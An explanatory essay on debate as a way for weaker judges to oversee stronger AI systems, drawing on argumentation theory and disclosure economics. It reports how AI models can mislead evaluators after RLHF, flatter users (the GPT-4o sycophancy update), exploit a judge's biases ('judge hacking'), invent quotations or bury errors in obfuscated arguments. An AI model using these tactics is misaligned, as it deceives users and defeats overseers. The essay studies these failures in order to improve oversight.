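# AI debate as an oversight method: can a weaker judge tell which side has the better argument?

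## The debate proposal and its four premises

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people supervising them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and each earns a reward if it wins the verdict. The judge may be a person or an AI model. It is weaker than the debaters because it has less information, expertise or reasoning ability, and it could not reliably answer the question alone. The hope is that choosing between two opposing arguments is easier than answering the question, and easy enough that the verdicts can train far more capable systems to tell the truth.

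### Why approval can mislead

Developers train most AI assistants partly on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful and gives it no extra reward for being truthful.

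People can supervise many tasks by demonstrating what to do or by checking the result. A person can label a photograph, so a model can learn by imitation. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a robot's joints, but anyone can see whether the robot landed one. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives a harder example, a long report on public policy or experimental science, which the reader may be unable to write or check. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such work scalable oversight.

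Users of a commercial product have already approved of a model that was worse in important ways. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards. The update flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results on the company's standard tests had looked good and trial users had liked the model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The users were rating what pleased them, though, and had not been asked to check difficult answers.

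*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's output before and after RLHF. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten to judge a computer program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 points on the stories and 18.3 on the programs. This much-cited result needs to be read with the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, for which Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code. They reported that the model predicting human scores was never given the stories, and that the model being trained received them cut so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. They re-ran one setting with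 these faults fixed and a newer base model. In that test, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared, but they did not repeat the study with human raters.

They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but how strongly that incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF is unsettled. The faulty experiment is still a fair example of the situation debate is meant for, because the evaluator could not see the information it needed and the model could learn little besides persuasiveness.

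### The game

If a flaw in an answer is too subtle for a person to notice, a developer could train a second system to point it out. But the second system may be wrong, and its mistake may be just as hard to notice, so someone has to point out flaws in the criticism too, and so on. Irving and colleagues take this regress to its limit and get a game with five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
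2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" suggests this instruction for the judge in step 4: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The two debaters can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself, as the strongest Go and chess programs do. This keeps them evenly matched, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the developer can skip the argument and use the answer from step 2.

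The proposal depends on its central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The hope is that, if this is true, training will settle on honesty. Both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

The proposal's worked example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The judge cannot tell from this answer whether a better destination exists. Bob, the other debater, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and he would win if the debate stopped there. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing more that could change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali stands as the answer. At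 each stage, the debater who was about to lose supplied a fact the judge lacked.

The debate leaves out most of what bears on the choice, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, and Hawaii, which is warm and inside the United States. Alice should have lost for switching to Hawaii at the third turn, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. Penalizing a switch like that would be odd in a conversation between friends, but it keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and further replies, far too large to show anyone, and a debate follows one path through it. If a strong opponent was free to attack anywhere, chose this point and failed, the judge has some evidence that the rest of the tree would have held up too. Similarly, a beginner at Go can't assess a professional's moves but can see who won. The paper supports this intuition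 with a theorem from complexity theory, which shows that a judge with limited computing time can settle much harder problems by refereeing a perfectly played debate than by checking a single answer.

### The image experiment

Language models in 2018 could not hold such an argument, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the judge, they trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from a few of its lit pixels, picked at random. Both debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit, and the other chose a false one and announced it in advance. The debaters took turns revealing one lit pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. The judge then scored the two claimed digits, and the debater whose digit scored higher won.

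| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, lie not announced | Debate, lie announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns give the share of images on which the honest debater won. The dishonest debater won an image if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. Much of the gain comes from making the dishonest debater commit to one lie in advance. Without that commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest debater, who could change its lie as the pixels were revealed.

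These improvements are large, but they leave most questions about debate open. A dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, whereas almost any statement in a verbal argument can be false. The comparison is also with random pixels, so it mixes the benefit of having an informed party pick the evidence with the benefit of having an opponent. No condition let a single debater choose every pixel, which would have separated the two. The debaters also did not learn. A search program chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment approximates perfect play and does not show whether training would ever reach it.

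Most of the lies that worked were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. *AI safety via debate* says this is probably because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only lit pixels, so the honest debater could never show darkness where an 8 would have a stroke. Even in a game this simple, limiting the evidence gave the liar a reliable advantage.

They also tried an informal version with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. The debaters could say anything to the judge, but each could reveal only one pixel. The debaters found it extremely difficult to lie. Someone who explains away a cat's green eye as a blade of grass, for example, soon has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. The researchers left a formal test to later work.

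### Four premises

The claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" combines several assumptions. Within months, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether it holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, raised the related concerns that the simplest correct argument may be too complex for any human judge and that judges may have blind spots that no amount of practice removes. Stated in full, the argument for debate needs four premises.

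1. Rival debaters bring out what the judge needs to know.
2. A false case has a flaw that the opponent can find and show in a few steps.
3. The judge can tell a real flaw from a false accusation.
4. The judge's remaining errors do not systematically favour the wrong side, even after training has made the debaters good at winning.

Therefore the verdict tracks the truth, although the judge is weaker than the debaters.

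In the holiday example, Alaska would become the right answer if the passport office had suspended its expedited service. But if neither debater knew about the suspension, Bob's remark about the two-week service would go unanswered and Bali would win. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case of a coin toss, where debating how the coin landed is useless if nobody can reveal it.

Now suppose Bob defends Bali with a sixty-page itinerary of connecting journeys. Alice can work out that the whole trip is impossible but not which connection fails, and the debate reaches its limit before she can show the judge a bad one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, a long argument that is known to contain an error neither debater can feasibly locate.

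Or suppose Alice does name the suspended service, and Bob replies that she has misread the notice because it covers only applications by post. A judge who cannot interpret the notice cannot tell who is right. Irving and colleagues describe the same problem with a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, where the dispute narrows to one inference full of terms the judge doesn't know. They think a judge might still be able to check that the inference has a valid form, but they expect this suggestion to make readers uneasy. That unease is justified, because a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

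Last, suppose the judge usually copes with all of this but is biased toward beaches. At first this causes an occasional wrong verdict. Debaters who train against that judge will discover the bias, and then Alice has no reason to defend Alaska. Both debaters answer Bali and compete over who describes it better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the established name for this, judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. The 2018 paper anticipated one form of it, which exploits belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion.

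A failure does less damage if the judge notices it. In Bowman's version of the method, a judge who finds one debater clearly better but the case still incomplete can answer fifty-fifty, and many debates can end that way as long as the confident verdicts are right. A judge with a blind spot doesn't notice the failure, which makes the fourth premise the most worrying. Debate also has a requirement that concerns training rather than the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, has to assume that training has come close to the game's equilibrium. Training might instead cycle, with debaters becoming honest, forgetting how to expose lies, and then losing to the next debater that tries lying.

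### Consultancy, direct judging and a namesake

A judge who scores well after a debate may have known the answer beforehand, or might have done as well with a single adviser. Experimenters therefore use two comparison conditions. In direct judging, the judge decides without hearing any arguments. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, a single expert argues unopposed for one answer, and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time. Consultancy imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which an evaluator faces one capable source that may be misleading. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that it also resembles everyday use, since a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer hears from one model and no opponent.

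Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Debate's advantage is real, but consultancy is a rather weak baseline because the experimenters made the consultant wrong half the time. A judge who simply believed the consultant would score 50%, whereas one who believed a model that is right 90% of the time would score 90%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this weakness in their own comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which side to argue.

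Direct judging is a harder test for debate than consultancy, because debate must make the judge more accurate than it would be alone. Across nine tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that debate always beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the sides. It beat direct judging in hidden-evidence settings, where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In shared-evidence settings, where the judge saw the same evidence but reasoned less well than the debaters, its advantage over direct judging was small or absent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, later found gains over open consultancy in a shared-evidence setting, on three of five pairings of debater and judge. They used proposer-critic debate, in which one model offers an answer and a second agrees or disagrees with it. The critic helped when it was better than the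 judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said.

"Debate" also refers to a different technique. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds until they converged. On arithmetic problems, this raised accuracy from 67% for a single copy to 82%, while a majority vote without discussion reached 69%. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that voting alone did better on a broader set of seven benchmarks. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, voting averaged 76.9% and the best form of discussion 73.8%. Their mathematical explanation is that if each copy only shifts towards what its peers say, discussion doesn't change its expected confidence in the right answer.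 The copies in these exchanges aren't rewarded for exposing a peer's mistake, and no weaker judge has to choose a side, so neither result is evidence for or against the four premises.

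## What makes one argument better than another

A debate judge has to decide which side has the better argument, and "better" can mean at least four things. The argument's conclusion may be true. The argument may be cogent, which roughly means that it gives the listener good reason to accept the conclusion. It may survive the debate, because its defender could answer every objection raised. Or it may be persuasive. These qualities often go together, but for any two of them, an argument can have one without the other, as three variations on Alice and Bob's holiday debate show.

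Bob argues for Bali in all three variations. In the first, he cites the passport office's website, which promises an expedited passport in two weeks. The office suspended the service an hour ago, but nobody in the debate knows. Bob's argument is reasonable, unanswered and convincing, but Bali is the wrong choice. In the second, Bali is the right choice, but Bob's only reason is that a friend enjoyed it. Alice doesn't challenge this, and the judge picks Bali. In the third, Bali is again the right choice, and Bob gives good reasons and answers everything Alice says, but the judge has wanted to see a glacier since childhood and picks Alaska.

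| Bob's case for Bali | True? | Cogent? | Survives? | Persuades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated website | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One friend's holiday | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Good reasons, but the judge wants glaciers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer who trains models by debate wants true conclusions but can reward only what persuades the judge. The four premises are supposed to connect the two. If the debaters bring out the facts and expose the flaws in each other's cases, false cases won't survive. If the judge is also competent and unbiased, the cases that survive will be the ones that persuade. Philosophers of argument have mostly studied cogency, while computer scientists have mostly studied which arguments survive objections.

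### Cogency

Informal logic is the study of everyday arguments, which rarely have the strict form of a proof. Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, gives three conditions that such an argument must meet to be cogent. Its premises must be acceptable to the audience, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient grounds for it. In an argument for a holiday in Bali, "It never rains in Bali" fails on acceptability. "The hotel's owner is a generous man" may be acceptable but is irrelevant to where to go. "A friend enjoyed it" is acceptable and relevant, but far from sufficient. Sufficiency is the hardest condition to meet, because it requires relevant premises, and even those often don't give sufficient grounds.

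Acceptability is a weaker requirement than truth. Allen (2013) explains that Govier asks whether it is reasonable for the person addressed to accept the premises, while a rival view requires the premises to be true. Vorobej (2009), in *Cogency*, also makes the standard depend on the listener, defining an argument as cogent for a particular person in a particular context if it would be rational for that person to be persuaded by it.

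Both standards cause problems for a weaker judge. In a hidden-evidence setting, the judge cannot apply the truth standard. The judge can apply the acceptability standard, but arguments with false premises can meet it. If a debater invents a plausible quotation from the hidden text, the judge may have no reason to doubt it, and the argument is then cogent for the judge, though not for the debater who invented the quotation.

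Govier also points out that two people can have cogent arguments for opposite conclusions, because a premise can be acceptable but false, and good grounds can fall short of proof. A judge who examined each side's case separately could find both cogent. Even a valid argument from true premises may not convince its audience until someone deals with their objections. The philosopher Ralph Johnson therefore proposed that a complete argument needs a second layer that answers objections and discusses the alternatives. A complete case against Canada selling a nuclear reactor to China, for instance, would reply to the people who favour the sale.

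Govier largely agrees but doesn't think an arguer can be obliged to answer every objection. Somebody has to pick the ones that deserve an answer, and people are bad at doing this for their own views. Govier cites Deanna Kuhn's interviews with 160 people about the causes of unemployment, failure at school and reoffending. Between 30 and 40% could not describe a position different from their own, and half could not state an objection to their own. Debate gives the job of picking objections to an opponent and rewards the opponent for doing it well. That seems a sensible response to Kuhn's findings, at least when the opponent knows enough to find the objections that matter.

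### Critical questions

Walton spent much of his career cataloguing the objections that common types of argument invite. He called the types argumentation schemes, and attached a list of critical questions to each. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, works through the scheme for argument from expert opinion:

1. Source E is an expert in a subject that includes claim A.
2. E asserts that A is true.
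3. Therefore, A is true.

The conclusion is defeasible, meaning that it's reasonable to accept until something turns up against it. Walton lists six questions that test it.

- Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
- Field: is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
- Opinion: what did E actually assert that implies A?
- Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
- Consistency: does A fit with what other experts assert?
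- Backup evidence: does E have evidence for the assertion?

If one of these questions gets no adequate answer, the argument lapses. Each good answer makes it stronger.

Suppose an astronomer says that Pluto is not a planet, and we then learn that the astronomer is untrustworthy. That removes a reason to think Pluto isn't a planet without giving us any reason to think it is. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of objection an undercutter, and an argument for the opposite conclusion a rebutter. Van Eemeren and colleagues (2014), in *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence*, add a third kind, which undermines an argument by attacking a premise, such as the claim that the speaker is an astronomer. When there are only two answers to choose from, a judge can easily mistake an undercutter for a rebutter. If Alice shows that Bob's only reason for going to Bali is a bad one, Bali may still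 be the better destination.

It is less clear whether an objector has to back up a critical question with evidence. Walton thinks that asking some questions is enough to defeat an argument, while others need evidence behind them. For example, it seems fair to ask an expert for evidence without first proving that there is none, but an accusation of lying should come with some support. Carneades, a computer system that Walton helped develop, therefore sets the burden of proof separately for each question. A debate needs some rule of this kind. If no question needed evidence, a dishonest debater could win by asking questions until the turns ran out. If every question needed evidence, an honest debater could not challenge an unsupported claim about something they had no means of checking.

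Moti Mizrahi criticizes the lists, arguing that expert opinion gives weak support at best because in many studies experts did only slightly better than chance. Walton replies that this is a reason to question experts rather than ignore them. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* makes the related criticism that much of the work on such arguments neglects the evidence on how well experts perform, and it recasts Walton's questions in terms of probability. This criticism is fair, because a judge can learn from a list what to ask, but not how much a poor answer should lower confidence in the claim.

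When the judge in an AI debate takes a debater's word for something, the judge is relying on an argument from expert opinion. Several of the questions used to test such an argument can't separate the two sides. The debaters are often copies of one model, so they have the same expertise in the same field. Both are rewarded for winning, so neither has a role that makes it more trustworthy. Once they disagree, the consistency question gets the same answer for both, because an equally qualified expert contradicts each of them. That leaves the judge to compare what each debater asserted and what evidence each can show.

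### Attacks and the last word

An objection can be answered, and the answer can meet another objection. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung found a simple way to work out which arguments can still be accepted after these exchanges. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) ignores what the arguments are about and records only which ones attack which.

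An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs of them. The pair (B, A) means that B attacks A. A set of arguments S defends A if every argument that attacks A is attacked by some member of S, and F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, and it contains the arguments that a cautious reasoner should accept. If AR is finite, one can find the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing changes.

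Take three arguments from the holiday debate.

- A: Go to Bali, because an expedited passport takes only two weeks.
- B: The passport office has suspended the expedited service.
- C: The suspension covers only applications by post, and the judge can apply in person.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The empty set defends only arguments that nothing attacks, so F(∅) = {C}. The set {C} also defends A, because C attacks A's only attacker, so F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C} and Bob's argument for Bali is accepted.

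Without C, nothing attacks B, so F(∅) = {B}. This set does not defend A, because nothing in it attacks B. The grounded extension is therefore {B}, which excludes A.

The two calculations use the same passport office rules and differ only in whether Bob mentioned the exemption. A can also be defeated in other ways, because the judge has to decide which remarks count as attacks.

| What happens in the debate | Attacks the judge recognises | Grounded extension |
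|---|---|---|
| Bob gives C and the judge understands it | B on A, C on B | A, C |
| Bob never gives C | B on A | B |
| Bob gives C, but the judge doesn't see that it answers B | B on A | B, C |
| Alice adds an irrelevant remark, D, which the judge takes as an attack on C | B on A, C on B, D on C | B, D |

Every row applies Dung's definition correctly, but Bali wins only in the top one. A formally correct ranking therefore depends on what the debaters said and whether the judge assessed it correctly. In the bottom two rows, the judge failed to tell a real flaw from a false accusation. Debate assumes the judge can do this, and Dung's method doesn't help with it. The method also can't detect a lie. If the suspension in fact covers every application, C is false, but A still stands unless Alice knows this and has a turn left to say so.

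Dung sums up the principle with a proverb, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and his own example shows its drawbacks. Two people from warring countries argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the second's government does not recognise his. The second replies that the first's government does not recognise his either. The first answers that the second's government is terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins under Dung's rules because he spoke last, even though nobody has shown that his charge is true. This is a worry for any debate with a fixed number of turns.

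### Ties and the burden of proof

Sometimes every argument has a counterargument. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, which suggests that he was. These two arguments attack each other, so the empty set defends neither and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines a more credulous rule, under which a reasoner may accept either argument but not both. Van Eemeren and colleagues give a case where even this rule fails. If Ajax keeps beating Feyenoord, Feyenoord keeps beating PSV and PSV keeps beating Ajax, then each team's claim to be the best is defeated by another's, and the reasoner can accept none of them.

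A judge who has to name a winner needs a rule for cases that the arguments leave undecided. Under the burden of proof, the side that carries the burden loses such cases. Prakken, in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, traces the concept's place in this literature to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. For example, someone who proves an offer and an acceptance has normally done enough to establish a contract. The other party then has the burden of proving an exception, such as that one of the signatories was insane. If that party can't prove it, the contract stands, even if real doubt remains.

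The standard of proof determines how far ahead the side with the burden has to be. Carneades has four standards, named after legal ones: scintilla of evidence, preponderance of evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and beyond reasonable doubt. The preponderance standard requires the strongest argument in favour to outweigh the strongest argument against. Clear and convincing evidence also requires the favourable argument to reach a minimum weight and lead by a minimum margin. Suppose the strongest arguments weigh 0.7 for and 0.5 against, and clear and convincing evidence requires a weight of at least 0.6 and a lead of at least 0.3. The side with the burden wins under the preponderance standard but loses under clear and convincing evidence. In a debate, the judge would have to supply the weights.

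Irving and colleagues give neither debater the burden of proof, and their judge has to choose a winner. Bowman's version lets the judge answer fifty-fifty instead. A developer could also place the burden on whichever answer would do more harm if wrongly accepted, such as the claim that a program is safe to run. But the debater opposing that answer could then win without showing any flaw in it, by making the question look too complicated to settle. An obfuscated argument, whose error nobody can locate, would work well for this.

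### Is the formal work relevant to AI debate?

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debate as a game in which two systems reveal facts to a judge with limited patience. They concluded that the literature that grew out of Dung's paper "seems less relevant" because it concentrates on non-monotonic reasoning, in which claims can be retracted, and because it takes the language and structure of arguments as given, whereas they wanted to study how arguments relate to the world.

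I think their complaint about retraction is mistaken.

Reasoning is non-monotonic when a new premise can overturn a conclusion that followed from the old ones. For example, someone who has concluded that Tweety the bird can fly will drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A debate judge reasons this way throughout. In the original holiday debate, each new fact changed which destination looked right. A debate should leave the judge free to revise its conclusions but restrict a debater's freedom to take back its own statements, as Alice did when she switched to Hawaii.

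Prakken's history distinguishes theories of inference from theories of dialogue. Theories of inference, including Dung's, start from a fixed body of information and work out what follows from it. Theories of dialogue set rules for what speakers may say and withdraw while the information is still changing. The two can be combined by applying a theory of inference to whatever the speakers have said so far. Kovařík and Carey want rules of dialogue because they think debate may depend on commitments. For example, a debater who identifies a brown patch as a dog's ear has to stand by that when the judge checks a pixel. They recommend an earlier paper by Prakken as providing a suitable language for such rules.

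Their other reason, that this literature always takes the structure of arguments as given, is stronger, though not quite true. Pollock's 1987 system already built arguments out of premises and steps of inference, and later systems such as ASPIC+ do the same before applying Dung's definitions. But these systems still start from information and rules that somebody has supplied, and they don't test whether that material is accurate or complete. Kovařík and Carey were asking when the best strategy for winning is to give the true answer. Dung's definitions can't settle that question, because whether A is accepted doesn't depend on what the passport office has done. The definitions are useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether a verdict follows from the exchange the judge heard.

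### Scoring arguments without an answer key

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers, so researchers can count correct verdicts. Moral dilemmas usually have no agreed answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) instead scores the arguments themselves, using a combination of Walton's questions and Govier's conditions.

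They gave nine models 200 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas from the existing MoralChoice collection and let each model choose its own verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the scheme behind the model's argument, usually from a list of 13, and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma for the model to answer. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored each answer for acceptability, relevance and grounds, then scored the whole defence on similar criteria. Where possible, the researchers did this once for the reasoning a model produced before its verdict and once for the justification it gave afterwards, for a total of 6,778 scored defences.

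The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on any criterion, and a person settled the other cases. That rate is high partly because only 18.2% of the scored defences failed. Two judges who each failed a random 18% would agree about 70% of the time. The judges disagreed more often about the models that failed most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for two-thirds of the failures, and the judges disagreed on 29% and 30% of their defences, compared with less than 5% for every other model.

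| Model | Defences that failed on at least one criterion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% |

Llama and Claude had the two worst results. Llama often ignored the required answer format, so the judges were partly scoring a formatting fault. Claude was judging its own defences, but that probably doesn't explain its poor result, because GPT-5.4 found them insufficient at about the same rate.

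Most failures were of sufficiency, meaning that the answers were reasonable and relevant but did not support the verdict well enough. Few defences failed on acceptability, and hardly any failed on relevance. Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds, with medians of 738 and 767 words, but they contained more hedging. Words such as "might" and "perhaps" appeared in them about 13 times per thousand words, compared with 9 in the rest. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of defences. More often, they kept the verdict and qualified the claim behind it.

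Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't show whether a qualification was justified. A model that responds to a good objection by admitting its claim was too broad may lose marks, just as a model that dodges the question would. Debate has a similar bias, because conceding a point helps the other side. The scores also apply to the argument a model presents, which may not be the one it used. For every model whose reasoning the researchers could examine, the scheme changed between the reasoning and the justification on at least a fifth of the dilemmas.

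This scoring can rank defences by how well they answer the standard objections to their type of argument, and it can catch a defence that contradicts itself or misdescribes the case. It can't rank the verdicts, because two models could defend opposite choices and both earn full marks, as Govier's account of cogency allows. The critical questions also came from a fixed list, and Claude had instructions not to add facts to the dilemma, so an objection that depended on a further fact would never have come up, though an informed opponent might have raised it.

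Anyone who also wants to rank the verdicts has to bring in values. Giovannelli and Kent (2026) do this explicitly in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*. In their system, AI agents with different philosophical outlooks argue about contested questions, and a separate adjudicator assesses the exchange using a system of logic and a system of ethics that the user selects. Changing the adjudicator's values changed the overall direction in which the agents' beliefs moved.

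The choice of formula for combining claims can change which position ranks higher. Each agent rates the strength of its own claims from 0 to 1, and the system scores its overall position as the average rating multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. A position with one claim rated 0.95 scores 0.475, while a position with five claims each rated 0.6 scores 0.5. Carneades would rank the first position higher because it compares only the strongest argument on each side.

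## Whether rival debaters bring out the facts a judge lacks

Any method of ranking arguments can only use what the debaters have said, so it doesn't help when the decisive fact never comes up. Premise 1 is that rivalry will bring that fact out. Economists have studied a version of this idea since the 1980s, mostly in the context of courts, lobbyists and sellers. In many of their models, an informed party may stay silent or speak vaguely but cannot lie. This lets economists study whether the facts come out without also having to consider whether the judge can recognise a false claim.

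### The case for rivalry

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant. They found that whether it does depends on how shrewd and well informed the judge is, and on how far the parties' interests conflict.

Suppose an official register rates hotels from one to five stars and gives Bob's hotel in Bali two. Bob and Alice can see the register, but the judge can't. The more stars the judge expects, the more likely Bali is to win. Either debater may say something vague, such as "at least two stars", but the judge can check any statement and would catch a false one. The judge is naive and estimates the rating as the average of the numbers that the statements haven't ruled out.

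If only Bob speaks, he says "at least two stars". A judge who takes this at face value considers two, three, four and five equally likely and expects 3.5. A shrewder judge would reason that Bob would have said "at least three" if it were true, so the hotel must have two. The same reasoning defeats any other vague claim Bob could make, so a shrewd judge may not need a second debater. But this judge has to know what Bob wants and that he has seen the register.

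If Alice can reply, she says "at most two stars", which leaves only one possible number, so even the naive judge gets it right. The same argument works for any number of stars. Alice gains by proving the true number if the judge is about to settle on an estimate that is too high, and Bob gains by proving it if the estimate is too low. Only the correct estimate gives neither of them a reason to say more. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states more generally that all the facts are revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

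This is encouraging for AI debate, because a weaker judge may well be too naive to notice when a single adviser is misleading it. The result for naive judges depends on three assumptions.

- The judge can verify what the parties say.
- The parties' interests are opposed, so any mistake by the judge hurts one of them.
- Both parties know the relevant facts and can prove them.

If Bob could forge a page of the register, the judge could not tell whether the rating was five stars or two. If Alice and Bob both earned a commission on Bali, neither would mention the low rating. A zero-sum reward satisfies the second assumption, at least while the debaters defend different answers. Whether the other two hold depends on the task.

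### How a rival can fail to help

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition suppresses information. Two firms each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each firm can stay silent or publish a test that shows every patient whether its drug will work well for them. The table gives the share of patients who buy from Firm 1, followed by the share who buy from Firm 2.

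| | Firm 2 stays silent | Firm 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 stays silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Firm 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each firm sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stay silent and patients learn nothing. Both firms would sell more if both published, and two firms that colluded to maximise their joint sales would tell patients everything. The competing firms stay silent because each controls the evidence about its own drug. If each could also publish tests of the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

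Debate is better at bringing out the facts a judge lacks when both debaters have read the same document, since each can quote the passages that hurt the other. A model reporting on work that only it observed is closer to a drug firm testing its own drug, because no rival has seen the evidence it might leave out.

Rivals may also know different things. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties who each hold a separate piece of evidence, or none, and may face a cost for revealing or concealing it. When neither has a cost, a party reveals exactly what it would have revealed without a rival, so adding a rival gives the judge only the evidence that the rival itself reveals.

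If revealing evidence costs money, each party reveals less when it has a rival. Suppose Bob has a mildly favourable fact. If he says nothing, the judge will suspect him of hiding something worse, so he has a reason to pay to reveal the fact. If Alice is also due to give evidence, Bob expects hers to move the judge part of the way back towards what he believes to be true. Silence then does him less harm, so he stays silent more often. The judge can lose more from Bob's silence than it gains from Alice's evidence, even though the two want opposite verdicts. The effect reverses if concealing evidence costs money instead, for instance because auditors may discover the concealment and impose a fine. In that case, an extra party always helps the judge.

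The model has no word limits, but in a debate that does, a debater who uses a turn on one fact cannot use it on another, which might act like a penalty for disclosure. Penalising a debater for leaving out a relevant fact it knew would be safer than penalising it for each fact it mentions, but a developer could only do this if it discovered the omission.

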